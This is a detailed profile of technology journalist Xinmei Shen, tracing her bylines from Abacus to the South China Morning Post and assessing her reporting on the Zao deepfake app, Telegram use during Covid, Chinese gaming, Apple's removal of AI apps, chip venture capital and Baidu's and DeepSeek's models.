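# Xinmei Shen: a career in technology reporting, from Abacus to the South China Morning Post

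## Shen's career record and the two newsrooms

Xinmei Shen reports on Chinese technology for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. Shen earlier wrote for Abacus, a site SCMP launched in 2018 to explain Chinese apps, gadgets and games to readers abroad. In June 2020, SCMP merged Abacus into its technology desk and ended its separate website.

Shen's dated record begins in September 2019 with a test of the face-swapping app Zao for Abacus. In May 2020, a few weeks before the merger, Shen wrote a short article on cartoon singers who helped to sell kitchen appliances. Shen's SCMP stories include one from 2023 on app removals and one from 2025 on the search company Baidu. The latest found is dated 2 May 2026 and lists Shen as sole author. It appears in the feed South China Morning Post's *Policy*, a machine-readable list of the newspaper's technology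 policy stories. For that article, Shen interviewed Steve Sun, founding managing partner of the investment firm Dalton Venture, about Hong Kong's attempt to become a technology hub. The city had recently picked Sun's firm to invest in local start-ups under a HK$2 billion (US$250 million) scheme. The feed stops at 4 May 2026, so Shen may well have published more since.

All of this rests on bylines. A byline is good evidence that someone wrote a story for a particular outlet, but it reveals little else about their working life. SCMP normally provides more detail on an author page. South China Morning Post's *Howard Liu*, for instance, describes Liu as a technology reporter in Beijing who covers chips and AI, came from Caixin Media and studied at Columbia University. No such page or trade press profile can be found for Shen. No public source therefore establishes Shen's job title, the city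 where Shen works, when Shen joined either newsroom, the beat SCMP assigned, or Shen's education and earlier jobs.

Shen's stories are not reliable evidence of where she works or what beat she covers. An interview about Hong Kong doesn't establish that she is based there, because reporters often interview people in other cities. Nor does a story on SCMP's policy list establish that she is a policy reporter, because the list is loose. It also includes a story by Ben Jiang on a fall in the shares of the video platform Kuaishou and one by Vincent Chow on a new plug-in for the messaging app WeChat. The September 2019 article shows only that Shen had joined Abacus by then.

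### Abacus

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, announced in December 2015 that it was buying SCMP and its media assets, as Hong Kong Free Press (2016) recounted. By September 2016 the newspaper was closing its Chinese-language sites, and its managers had reportedly told staff at an internal meeting that SCMP's main target was people who read English. SCMP then expanded with a set of specialised sites, which Garcia Media (2018) described as covering subjects that readers said in consumer surveys they wanted more of and that few news outlets covered well. Abacus covered technology, Inkstone offered a daily digest of Chinese life and politics, and SCMP planned a third site on food and travel.

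The fullest account of what the South China Morning Post (SCMP) wanted from Abacus is the newspaper's own entry for best digital news start-up at the Asian Digital Media Awards 2018. SCMP had set Abacus up as a start-up within the company, with an independent editorial team of seven under Ravi Hiranand and a small product team to build the site. Abacus covered "China tech for the rest of the world", and the entry mentions American readers in particular. SCMP estimated from its own research that only about 5 per cent of Western media's coverage dealt with Chinese technology. Although the entry was written to win a prize, the estimate explains the choice of formats well enough. American readers might never have heard of Xiaomi or paid with a QR code, so Abacus published company histories and biographies of founders, explained how technologies familiar in China worked, and compared Chinese phones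 and drones with international rivals. The entry names only Hiranand from the editorial team, so it doesn't establish whether Shen was one of the original seven.

Hiranand had spent 14 years at CNN International in Hong Kong, where in 2011 he launched *News Stream*, a programme that focused heavily on technology. He became SCMP's executive producer in January 2018, in charge of Abacus's content and editorial direction, according to *Ravi Hiranand*, a speaker biography from WAN-IFRA, the international association of news publishers. In a launch statement that Talking Biz News quoted, Hiranand promised reviews, explanations of trends and coverage of censorship, and wrote that "we're not here to be a cheerleader." He gave the example of facial recognition, which may help the police catch criminals but also lets companies or the government track private citizens. Marketing-Interactive's *SCMP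 launches Abacus as a window into China’s booming tech scene* reported that the site also planned to cover viral trends and run hands-on tests of apps, as Shen did with Zao.

SCMP's own documents give slightly different dates for the launch of Abacus. The award entry gives February 2018, but the press release from the South China Morning Post (2018) announced the launch on 13 March, and South China Morning Post's *Inkstone, a Digital News Brand and Platform* also places it in March, the month of Inkstone's own debut. Barclay's *The Post launches Abacus, a news site* reports that Hiranand and colleagues rang the opening bell at the New York Stock Exchange on a Friday, which was a different day from the press release, since 13 March 2018 was a Tuesday. The site probably went up in February and SCMP held the formal launch in March, though none of these documents explains the difference. The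 discrepancy doesn't affect Shen's record, since the first dated byline comes about a year and a half later.

Alibaba's ownership matters more, because Shen wrote about Alibaba. *Virtual anime idols join China's live streaming ecommerce craze*, published in May 2020, covered a live-streamed sale on Tmall, an Alibaba shopping platform. It disclosed in brackets that Abacus is a unit of SCMP, which Alibaba owns. The coverage was not especially favourable. Shen gave the sale's reported audience of 2.7 million, but pointed out that nobody knew how many products it had sold and that one well-known salesman had drawn 48 million viewers the month before. One short article cannot show how freely Abacus covered its parent company, but it does show that the site disclosed the connection where it was relevant.

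Alibaba still appears to own the newspaper. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *South China Morning Post* lists Alibaba Group as owner and SCMP Publishers as publisher, but it is weaker evidence than a company filing and doesn't cover any changes since then.

### The move to the technology desk

On 15 June 2020, Abacus moved from abacusnews.com to a section of the South China Morning Post's website. The newspaper retired the old address but kept the newsletter and social media accounts. In a notice to readers, *Abacus is moving*, the Abacus team wrote that it had always been part of the newspaper and was "joining forces" with the technology desk to form one of the largest teams reporting on Chinese technology. The team promised the same mix of gadgets, games and cultural trends.

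John Artman, the editor who explained the merger most fully, had not carried it out. The South China Morning Post's *SCMP Appoints John Artman as the Post’s Technology Editor* (2020) announced his appointment on 1 September 2020, eleven weeks after the move. He came from TechNode, another site about Chinese technology, where he had been editor-in-chief, according to the Milken Institute's *John Artman*. So he knew the subject well, and he inherited two teams with different habits.

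In Telum Media's interview *Telum Talks To... John Artman, Technology Editor, South China Morning Post*, Artman described what he hoped each team would take from the other. He liked Abacus's voice and choice of topics, and he expected the technology desk to produce more stories in that style. He expected "more hard-hitting journalism" from the Abacus team. Both teams were to "humanise technology", by which Artman meant telling stories that people outside China could relate to, including stories about people the technology boom had left behind. He also wanted to keep improving the desk's business journalism with new formats.

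The editor was only a few months into the job and was talking to a company that serves public relations firms, so these remarks are better read as a plan than as a report of results. They do suggest that an Abacus writer in late 2020 would have faced an editor who valued the light touch but also wanted harder news. Zhou Xin, a later technology editor, spoke to the same company for Telum Media's *Telum Talks To... Zhou Xin, Technology Editor, South China Morning Post* and put regulation first among the desk's three main areas. Zhou was interested in how changing rules and policies affect China's technology industry and its investors. If Shen's stories move from apps towards policy after the merger, the desk's priorities could explain the shift even if Shen's own preferences stayed the same.

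Shen almost certainly moved with the rest of the Abacus team, but no source describes it. The closest is the question-and-answer version of *Abacus is moving*, from the South China Morning Post (SCMP), which says that all of Abacus's journalists and editors would keep working on stories for Abacus, in closer contact with the technology desk. The answer names no one, and Artman did not mention Shen either. The transfer is therefore inferred from three facts: Shen was writing for Abacus in May 2020, SCMP moved the whole team in June and promised to keep its writers, and Shen's byline later appears on SCMP technology stories. Bylines cannot rule out a break in between, though nothing points to one. "Transfer" may also be too strong a word, since Abacus had always belonged to SCMP and Shen may not have changed employer.

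### How to date Shen's articles

Since the merger, Shen's Abacus articles can be mistaken for newspaper work. SCMP promised to keep the old Abacus stories available on its own website and copied them there. An article that Shen wrote for abacusnews.com in 2019 may now have an SCMP address and masthead, and look like something Shen wrote for the newspaper after June 2020. Anyone who sorted the articles by web address would date the start of Shen's newspaper work too early, or the end of the Abacus work too late.

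The article on virtual singers has no date in its text on SCMP's website, but it can be dated to May 2020. A line under Shen's name states that it originally appeared on Abacus. Shen refers to an event "on May 1" and to another live stream "last month", so she was writing in May. The coronavirus pandemic was already under way, which rules out any year before 2020. By May 2021 abacusnews.com had been closed for almost a year, so a new story could hardly have appeared there first.

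The word "Abacus" on a page doesn't prove that a story came from the original site either. SCMP kept a feed called South China Morning Post's *Abacus* and still advertised it as a source of company news, internet trends and reviews of games and gadgets. The feed has carried an unsigned story about a Chinese solar panel maker that had leased space for a factory in Phoenix, Arizona. The subject is far from games and gadgets, and the story describes the lease as a win for the Biden administration. President Biden took office in January 2021, seven months after the original site closed, so the story cannot have come from there.

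The article addresses do not help much either. In the 2026 policy feed, each one contains a section name and a serial number but no date, and the numbers do not quite follow the order of publication. Shen's article of 2 May is numbered 3352173, while an opinion article that SCMP published two days later has a lower number, 3352098. A two-day gap hardly matters, but for an article that SCMP copied from another site, the error could be months or years, because the serial number does not distinguish the day the story first appeared from the day SCMP copied it. The best evidence is the publication date on the original Abacus page, where one survives. Otherwise, the line stating that a story first appeared on Abacus places it before the middle of June 2020, and the events Shen mentions can often narrow the date to a month.

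## Reporting on apps and online culture at Abacus

At the end of August 2019, the Chinese app Zao became a craze almost as soon as it came out. Users supplied one selfie and chose a clip from a film or television series, and the app put their face on one of the actors. A subsidiary of Momo, a Chinese live-streaming and dating company, made the app. Shen (2019) went through it step by step for Abacus in *We tested Zao, the viral Chinese deepfake app*. This is the earliest signed article by Shen found so far, and it explains its method more fully than any of the other Abacus pieces.

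Such a clip is a deepfake, a video, image or recording in which AI has inserted or imitated a person's face or voice. Shen explained that deepfakes began to attract wide attention in 2017, and that people soon worried about convincing fakes of news events or public officials. Making one still took a computer and many photographs, but Zao users needed only a phone and one picture. Deepfakes were also a newer subject in China than elsewhere. In February 2019, a video had put a famous Chinese actress's face into an old television show, and many viewers liked it. That July, Chinese media reported that people were selling deepfake pornography of female celebrities.

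### The Zao test

Zao got into trouble after people noticed, over its first weekend, a clause in its user agreement that, in Shen's words, gave the app maker "global rights to all user-generated photos". Caixin Global's *Face Swap App Zao Apologizes for User Confusion and Promises Data Protection* (2019) described it as a free, worldwide right to use any image or video created on the platform. Sixth Tone's *Chinese ‘Deepfake’ App Censured Over Privacy Concerns* (2019) reported that Zao could sell users' photos and videos to third parties. The three descriptions are compatible, since a licence broad enough to allow resale would cover the other uses too.

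The alarm led Alipay, one of China's main payment services, to explain that the technology did not threaten payments by facial recognition, Caixin Global reported. Zao changed the agreement and apologised. On Wednesday 4 September, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said that it had spoken to Momo and demanded strict checks on the privacy problems users had raised. Shen's article does not mention the ministry because it was published before that statement. The news service LINE Today posted its copy at 12:09 a.m. that Wednesday.

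Shen first described the page new users would see when they opened the app, which showed clips including Chinese historical dramas, Japanese television shows and Western films. Zao said that some clips came from partners, but Shen found none of those. Most appeared to be uploaded by users, and Zao said it did not hold the copyright to user uploads. When Shen tried to upload a video, the app required users to apply for that function but did not explain what an application required.

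While testing Zao, Shen tried to put Leonardo DiCaprio's face from a recent photograph onto his younger self in *Titanic*. The app blocked the attempt and displayed a message that it had recognised a public figure and that the picture might violate that person's rights. Shen then uploaded pictures of other well-known people to find out how many Zao would recognise.

Zao recognised and blocked DiCaprio and twelve other people. They were the actors Keanu Reeves, Kevin Hart and John Bradley; Lady Gaga; the technology executives Elon Musk and Tim Cook; Carrie Lam, then the leader of Hong Kong; the American news presenter Anderson Cooper and his mother, Gloria Vanderbilt; the tennis player Roger Federer; and the footballers Lionel Messi and Virgil van Dijk. Only the American comedian Bill Hader got through. Shen also tried the cartoon heroine of Disney's *Mulan*, but the app rejected her because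 it wrongly detected that her eyes were closed.

Shen warned that the filter's thirteen-to-one result "wasn't conclusive". Zao also rejected many pictures for low resolution, including some that Shen thought were very sharp, and those rejections do not show whether Zao recognized the faces. Shen does not say how many there were or whether each person was tested more than once, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate from the list. The Hader result is also unclear, because Zao may have had no record of his face, or may have had one and failed to match it to that particular photograph.

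Zao put no restrictions on selfies, but a picture from the phone's camera roll, such as one of Hader, worked in only ten clips, and the user could not share them. The developers anticipated that users would record the screen instead, so they added a drifting watermark with a notice in Chinese that the image had not passed a portrait check.

These limits on camera-roll pictures probably mattered more than the celebrity filter because they covered everyone. The filter's database of famous faces did nothing for a private person whose photograph was on someone else's phone. Shen does not report trying the harder test of pointing the selfie camera at a printed photograph.

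When the app did accept a picture, the clip was ready within eight seconds. Shen included a Twitter post by a user named Allan Xia, whose clip of himself as DiCaprio had taken slightly less time. Shen found that the results looked natural at a glance and were sometimes impressive. On a second look, some movements were jerky, and the effect failed completely when the original actor turned sideways.

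Shen also asked what Zao did with the photographs afterwards. Testing the app could not show what the company kept on its servers, so Shen relied on Zao's published apology, in which the company said it stored none of the data. The company also distinguished between the picture a user uploaded and the "fabricated images" it made from that picture, which it did not count as users' real information. Caixin Global reported that Zao also promised to remove related information, as regulations required, when a user deleted an account or uninstalled the app. This fits awkwardly with the claim that Zao stored no data, since there would then be nothing to remove, but the first promise may have been about faces and the second about account details. Shen tried to reach the Zao team but could not.

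### Short items based on other people's figures

Anyone with a phone and a picture of Keanu Reeves could have repeated part of the Zao test, but outsiders usually have to rely on someone else's count of an online audience. Shen had to do so for the Tmall sale of 1 May 2020. For about an hour, two virtual idols, computer-generated characters who perform as pop singers, appeared next to a human host and helped to describe coloured contact lenses, body wash and electric cookers, including a Pikachu-themed cooker by the Chinese appliance maker Midea.

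Luo Yonghao, a technology celebrity with well-known debts, drew 48 million viewers, compared with 2.7 million for the Tmall event, and sold US$15 million of goods, or about 31 US cents a viewer. The Tmall event had no host as famous, and Shen suggested that one of the idols, Luo Tianyi, might have helped because anime fans like her. Without a sales figure for the Tmall event, we can't tell whether the idols sold more or less per viewer. The item is better evidence that Tmall was trying out virtual hosts than that they worked.

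App Annie, a company that tracks app downloads and spending, ranked the biggest apps of the 2010s. In an item from the previous winter, *China’s TikTok, Kwai and Tencent Video are among the biggest apps*, Shen (2019) picked out the Chinese entries for readers abroad. TikTok was seventh by downloads, although it had launched only in 2017, and the mobile browser UC Browser was eighth, both ahead of YouTube and Twitter. By consumer spending, the video services Tencent Video and iQiyi came fourth and sixth.

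Some of these names needed explaining to American readers. Shen cited *Wall Street Journal* figures showing that UC Browser had 51 per cent of India's mobile browser market in 2017 and 41 per cent of Indonesia's, and attributed its growth to a small app that suited cheap phones. Shen again disclosed the link with Alibaba, which owned UC Browser. For the video services, Shen used the companies' quarterly reports, which showed that iQiyi had 105 million paying subscribers and Tencent Video had 100.2 million, up 22 per cent from a year earlier.

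App Annie ranked Kwai, the international version of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, tenth by spending. Shen's most useful addition was to point out that the ranking did not show how much of that money came from China. App Annie did not answer a request for more detail, but Shen found an estimate from Sensor Tower, another tracking company, that 99 per cent of Kuaishou's worldwide revenue in the second quarter of 2019 came from inside China. The estimate covers only three months of the decade in App Annie's ranking, but it makes heavy spending outside China look unlikely.

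Shen found similar limits in the rest of the ranking. App Annie gave TikTok's position but not its number of downloads, so readers could not tell how far ahead of YouTube it was. The results also depended on what was counted. Two Chinese games, Tencent's *Honor of Kings* and NetEase's *Fantasy Westward Journey*, were sixth and seventh among games by spending, but no Chinese game made the list of most downloaded games.

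In the Zao test, Shen uses "I" for particular attempts and "we" for Abacus, and jokes that Bill Hader is about to star in a film with the actor Daniel Wu. The short items mostly avoid the first person. They are also much weaker as original reporting, because they rely entirely on other people's counts. In both forms, though, Shen is careful to point out what the evidence can't establish.

### Interviews and personal data

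By the spring of 2020 Shen was also writing longer articles on darker subjects. In *How Telegram became a refuge for WeChat users during the coronavirus outbreak*, Shen (2020) interviewed people who had turned to the foreign messaging app for news of the epidemic. WeChat, Tencent's messaging app and China's largest social platform, was removing many posts about the virus, and many users said that it had suspended or closed their accounts. China blocks Telegram, so its users there needed a VPN to get around the block.

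Xiang Bao, a digital media worker in Hangzhou who used a pseudonym, relied on a Telegram channel rather than the encrypted chats the app is known for. Channels let an administrator broadcast public messages to any number of subscribers. This one had more than 87,000 and sent out dozens of updates a day on new cases, each with a link to an official source or a news outlet.

A second channel, with about 14,000 subscribers, preserved posts and articles that had vanished from the Chinese internet. One of its founders, a former journalist in Beijing, told Shen that she and a student checked the more than ten messages about censored posts that subscribers sent in each day. For example, an article might still appear in the stored results of the search engine Baidu while its link led to an error page. The pair had decided against a group chat because members can see one another and the authorities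 might have been watching. Shen cautioned that a censored post is not necessarily accurate.

Readers could not repeat these interviews as they could the Zao test. Shen quoted four interviewees, and only Charlie Sheng, co-founder of a financial technology start-up in Hong Kong, appeared under her own name. The others had good reason to be careful. A video producer in Beijing joked that "on WeChat, we always follow the Party". All four already used Telegram, so they could explain why people joined it, but not how many did.

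The article is suitably modest about the number of users involved. Telegram did not reply to Shen's questions about its Chinese users, and App Annie's data showed no jump in downloads on China's iPhone app store like the one in Hong Kong during the 2019 protests. Even if every subscriber to the larger channel had been in China, they would have made up about one in ten thousand of the country's 850 million internet users. "Refuge" fairly describes what Telegram meant to these people, provided it isn't taken to mean a mass migration.

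Shen returned to the epidemic a couple of months later. *Personal information collected to fight Covid-19 is being spread online in China* describes how spreadsheets of people who had travelled from Wuhan were passed around WeChat groups in January 2020. According to Chinese media reports Shen cited, the spreadsheets contained real names, national identity numbers, phone numbers and home addresses. Strangers called the travellers, some to tell them to go back and others to ask whether they had been eating wild animals. The problem later affected people all over China, as local governments and organisations gathered data to track people's movements. A photograph taken on 2 May 2020 and a line crediting Abacus date the article to between early May and mid-June, within weeks of Shen's item on virtual idols.

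Shen wrote about faces again in *Facial recognition data leaks are rampant in China*. SCMP filed this article under Abacus, but it almost certainly appeared after the June 2020 merger, because Shen quoted from a seminar held on 23 September and the pandemic was already under way. The spelling also suggests a later date, since the May article uses the American "traveling", while this one uses the British "neighbourhood" and "organisations".

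Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had objected when her housing compound decided to install facial recognition at its entrance. She sent legal letters to the property managers and the neighbourhood committee, whose head told her that the local police had demanded the system. It was still installed, but residents could keep using their access cards. Shen pointed out that most neighbourhoods had no law professor to argue for that option, and that not everyone in China could choose a card over facial recognition, whereas people had been able to delete Zao or never install it.

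## Reporting on games, policy, chips and AI at SCMP

Shen's next story with a known date after the article on facial recognition is from June 2022, two years after Abacus joined the technology desk. Abacus had covered games too, but Shen now wrote about them as business news. In *Chinese video gaming revenue falls in May, a third month of decline*, Shen reported the research firm Gamma Data's estimate that the industry took in 22.9 billion yuan (US$3.4 billion) that May, 6.74 per cent less than a year earlier.

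Gamma Data blamed mobile games, whose revenue fell 10.85 per cent to 16.6 billion yuan. These percentages imply that mobile game revenue fell by about 2 billion yuan and the whole industry's by only about 1.7 billion, so revenue from all other games must have risen slightly from the year before.

Shen gave two reasons for the fall, a slowing economy and the after-effects of a government campaign. Regulators had stopped licensing new games for eight months from the summer of 2021, after limiting the hours that minors could play. They had since approved 105 titles, but the two latest lists included nothing from the industry's giants, Tencent and NetEase. A licence freeze should leave the market short of strong new games, and a weak economy should make players spend less on existing ones. Gamma Data reported that new mobile games did poorly and that the big hits earned less than in 2021, so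 its figures fit both explanations but don't show which mattered more.

### An inspection at DouYu

On the evening of 8 May 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, announced an inspection of DouYu, a video game streaming company in Wuhan. In *China begins on-site inspection of … Douyu*, Shen reported that a working group from the CAC's provincial office would stay at the company for a month. The CAC complained of "serious" problems, including pornography, but gave few details. DouYu's shares fell by as much as 15 per cent before Nasdaq opened that day.

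Shen called the inspection rare and gave figures to support this. In the first three months of 2023, the CAC had shut down 4,208 websites and summoned 2,203 operators for meetings, including DouYu, so a summons was fairly ordinary. But the last on-site inspection the CAC had announced was 14 months earlier, at Douban, a social media platform known for relatively liberal discussion.

TechNode's *Short video platform Douyu fined for obscene content* (2023) reported the penalties that led to the inspection. The CAC had punished DouYu in February along with several larger video platforms, including Douyin and Kuaishou, and fined it again on 30 April after another check for illegal content. The working group was the third measure against the company in about three months. This history explains why the CAC picked DouYu for an inspection that was unusual, as Shen's comparison with Douban shows.

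Shen also distinguished the licensing of games from the policing of online content. The National Press and Publication Administration, which licenses games, had eased up on developers by resuming monthly approvals, including for games from Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba, which Shen identified as SCMP's owner. The harsher treatment of DouYu, a platform for watching games, came from a different agency, so its inspection was not a sign that the crackdown on games had returned.

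### Apple's removal of AI apps

On Tuesday 1 August 2023, Apple removed more than a hundred apps offering services like ChatGPT from its Chinese app store. Shen's report, *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*, relied partly on data from Qimai, a Chinese platform that tracks mobile apps. The data showed which apps had gone and roughly when. For example, ChatGAi Plus, a chatbot that also translated and wrote text, had ranked ninth among paid apps until it disappeared on Tuesday afternoon.

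Qimai's data did not show why Apple had removed the apps, so Shen used a screenshot posted on X by Zhenlu Zuo, a developer behind OpenCat, one of the removed apps. In the notice it showed, Apple told developers that their apps contained material that was illegal in China, and cited tighter regulation of deep synthesis and generative AI. Chinese regulations use "deep synthesis" to mean technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, so the term covers both chatbots and the face-swapping that Shen had tested in Zao.

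Apple's notice concerned two sets of rules. Apple urged developers to comply with the provisions on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023, including by getting a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The other set, a regulation on generative AI, would not take effect until 15 August, two weeks after the removals.

The later regulation was broader. According to 9to5Mac, a site about Apple products, seven Chinese regulators wrote it together, and it applied to text, pictures, audio and video. Companies offering generative AI to the public would have to "adhere to core socialist values" and avoid generating false information or anything that endangered national security. W.Media's *Apple Removes ChatGPT-style Apps from Chinese App Store* (2023) reported that they would also have to register their services and carry out security assessments before launch.

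Shen's headline linked the removals to regulations about to take effect, which is reasonable on timing. But a developer who read only the headline might have concluded that there were two weeks left to comply, when Apple was already asking for a licence under rules that were seven months old. The approaching deadline may explain the timing of the removals, though neither the Qimai data nor the screenshot can confirm that.

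The hardest case to explain is Spark, a chatbot from iFlytek, a Chinese company known for voice recognition. iFlytek had launched the app with much publicity on 29 June. Apple removed it with the others, but it was back on Wednesday morning. iFlytek explained on a website for investors that the app had gone through an update. This did not make clear whether the update fixed a legal problem or why Apple had removed the app. Shen reported the explanation as the company's and did not endorse it.

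#### TechNode's version

Cheyenne Dong, who covered the same removals for TechNode, quoted Apple's statement in its notice that it was acting "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government". The words Shen quoted gave illegality as the reason but did not show whether Apple had made that judgement itself. Dong's quotation shows that Apple attributed the decision to the authorities.

Dong also cited a report by a Chinese outlet, China Star Market. An unnamed source close to the regulators had told the outlet that the apps did not meet standards for collecting and using data, and that their return would probably "take a long time". Spark returned after about 12 hours. Either the source was wrong or Spark's problem was different from that of the other apps, and a single anonymous remark is not enough to show which.

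OpenCat ran on ChatGPT and had no MIIT licence, which Dong thought might have contributed to its removal. Spark was removed too, although it ran on iFlytek's own model, so a campaign against foreign models can't fully explain the removals. Another Chinese chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, stayed in the store, but only people with an invitation code could use it. Spark's public launch may have put it at greater risk than a restricted trial would have, but this is a guess based on two apps, and neither Apple nor the ministry gave it as a reason.

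The two accounts agree on the main facts, but Shen's is stronger on what happened to particular apps and Dong's is stronger on possible causes. Dong's figures are a little imprecise because she wrote of more than a hundred removals in her opening but of "dozens" when she described the Qimai data.

### How other outlets used Shen's report

Several outlets picked up the Apple story within a day or so. MacTech's *Apple removes more than a hundred apps offering ChatGPT-like services* (2023) repeated Shen's opening paragraphs almost unchanged and credited the newspaper. 9to5Mac did much the same, adding that Apple often removes apps to satisfy local rules, most often in China. AppleInsider's *Apple removes over 100 ChatGPT-like apps from China's App Store* noted that Apple had earlier removed games from the Chinese store over missing licences, in batches of about 30,000, 94,000 and 44,000. The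 AI apps were far fewer, but they made up much of a new and popular category.

These copies preserve an earlier version of Shen's article. Both MacTech and 9to5Mac list Spark among the removed apps and do not mention its return the next morning. SCMP evidently published the story on Tuesday and added Spark's return on Wednesday.

Outlets that repeated Shen's reporting also introduced small errors. Shen had quoted Apple as objecting to illegal "content". PYMNTS's *Apple Removes Generative AI Apps From China App Store* changed the quoted word to "data", which would suggest a privacy problem rather than a problem with what the chatbots produced. AppleInsider wrote that SCMP had seen Apple's note, which readers could easily have taken to mean that the newspaper had obtained the document itself. Shen had said that the wording came from a screenshot posted by a developer.

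Shen's quotation was also slightly inexact. Dao Insights' *AI apps taken down from China's App Store* gives a fuller text of the notice, in which Apple tells one developer about one app that "it includes content that is illegal in China". Shen changed this to "they include", which doesn't affect the meaning, but strictly the altered words belonged outside the quotation marks.

PYMNTS asked Apple for comment itself and got no immediate reply. Most of the rest is repetition, so five or six articles about the removals do not provide that many independent confirmations. The independent evidence is still Qimai's data, the notice, and whatever China Star Market's source knew.

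Other outlets had used Shen's work in the same way before. China Economic Review's brief *Third month of decline for video game revenue* consists almost entirely of the first three paragraphs of Shen's article on game revenue. Both that brief and 9to5Mac's article credit the South China Morning Post but don't name Shen, so a search for "Xinmei Shen" would miss them.

### Government plans for data and chips

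By early 2024 Shen was also covering the Chinese government's efforts to promote technology industries it wanted. *China unveils 3-year ‘data action plan’*, published that January, described a programme from the National Data Administration, a new agency whose job was to make data useful to the economy. The agency wanted more than 300 "representative" uses of data in practice by 2026. It also wanted the data industry to grow by 20 per cent a year, which would make it about 73 per cent larger after three years.

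*China releases action plan to promote data-powered development* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, presented the plan more broadly, reporting that 17 government departments had issued it and that it covered 12 sectors, including manufacturing, finance and low-carbon development. Shen's story, which SCMP filed under artificial intelligence, gave more attention to AI. It described government plans to make data available for Chinese large language models and to have research institutes and leading companies build high-quality datasets for training them.

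Shen described large language models as "the technology used to train AI applications like ChatGPT", which is slightly muddled. Developers train the model on large amounts of text, and an application such as ChatGPT then runs on it. The quality of that text affects what the model learns, which helps explain why the agency cared about datasets. The agency acknowledged that China's supply of data was often poor and that data did not circulate well between those who held it and those who could use it, but a target of 300 uses would not by itself fix either problem.

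In July 2024, Shen covered venture capital in *Semiconductor, AI firms dominate venture capital deals in China amid government push*, which drew on a report by the research firm Preqin. China had accounted for 90 per cent of the world's venture capital investment in chips in 2023. The total was US$22.2 billion, more than double the US$9.5 billion of 2022, even though venture funding in China overall was still falling sharply.

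Shen then listed the three largest deals, in which Changxin Xinqiao Memory Technologies raised the equivalent of US$5.4 billion, Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor US$4 billion and Hua Hong Chengdu US$3.2 billion. City authorities led the deals with Sino IC Capital, which manages the state-backed chip investment vehicle known as the Big Fund. Preqin described the three deals as half of the year's chip investment, though by Shen's figures they come to US$12.6 billion, or about 57 per cent.

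Without the three state-backed investments, the 2023 total would have been US$9.6 billion, almost exactly the same as in 2022. The comparison is a little unfair, because 2022 presumably had some large deals of its own. Still, those three investments account for the doubling, so it is poor evidence that private investors had suddenly become keen on Chinese chips.

Alongside the record year, Shen reported a slowdown in the first half of 2024, when chip companies in China raised only US$1.6 billion in 128 deals, an average of US$12.5 million each. Preqin also found state-backed investors in about 60 of the 100 largest private market deals in China between 2021 and June 2024, twice as many as between 2017 and 2020. A good part of the venture capital in these deals was industrial policy rather than private investment in young companies.

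### Baidu's new models

In March 2025 Baidu released two multimodal AI models, Ernie 4.5 and Ernie X1, which could handle material such as images as well as text. Ernie X1 was the company's first multimodal reasoning model, a type that works through a problem in steps before answering. Baidu offered both free on the Ernie Bot website, a change from 2023, when it used invitation codes.

The title of Shen's report, *Baidu launches new AI models, touts superiority to DeepSeek, OpenAI on benchmarks*, presents the comparison as a boast. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions used to compare models. Shen took Baidu's claims from a statement on WeChat and attributed them to the company throughout.

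| Baidu's claim in March 2025 | Support that Shen reported |
|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on images, audio and video | Several benchmarks, including CCBench and OCRBench |
| Ernie 4.5 beat DeepSeek V3 on text | Several benchmarks |
| Ernie 4.5 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on text | Baidu's statement |
| Ernie X1 performed as well as DeepSeek R1 at half the price | A price list, but no benchmark results |

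Baidu claimed less than the headline suggested. It said it had beaten one OpenAI model on one group of tasks and roughly equalled another on text. A company that chooses its own benchmarks can pick those that suit it. The results on "several benchmarks" may be accurate, but they don't show how Ernie 4.5 did on the rest.

Baidu's claims about Ernie X1 had the weakest support. Shen reported that Baidu had given no benchmark results for the model, then quoted the company's claim that it was "on par with DeepSeek R1 at only half the price". Putting these two facts together was the most useful thing in the article, because R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, had impressed the market so much that a claim to match it would attract attention with or without evidence.

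The claim about price was easier to check than the claim about performance, which would have required testing both models. Baidu charged businesses 2 yuan (US$0.28) for every million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and 8 yuan for every million it produced. If "half the price" was exact, DeepSeek was charging 4 yuan and 16 yuan, which anyone could check against its price list.

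Shen explained that Baidu needed the attention because it had lost the advantage it gained in March 2023, when it became the first of China's big technology companies to launch a large language model after ChatGPT. Shen wrote that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were "galloping ahead" in winning users, but gave no figures in that sentence, which placed Alibaba, SCMP's owner, ahead of a competitor. The claim may well have been true, but it needed the same care that Shen had taken with Baidu's claims.

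### Shen's latest articles

Shen wrote about DeepSeek again in late April 2026, when the company released its long-awaited V4 model. Shen reported that V4 Pro, the most advanced version, ranked second among the leading open-source models (those that developers release for others to download and run), behind Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. This time the comparison came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, rather than from the company selling the model.

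V4 took second place, and Artificial Analysis found a clear improvement. Shen nevertheless opened with V4's failure to match its Chinese and American rivals, because it was judged against the shock that R1 had caused. The words "underwhelming or underrated" in the article's web address suggest that SCMP thought readers could see the result either way. The ranking covers only the models available that April.

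The latest article found is the 2 May 2026 interview on Hong Kong as a technology hub, in which Steve Sun told Shen that "fundamental, significant changes are indeed taking place". Sun was not a neutral judge, since the city had just picked his firm for its start-up scheme. Shen mentioned this in the article's first sentence and put "significant" in quotation marks.
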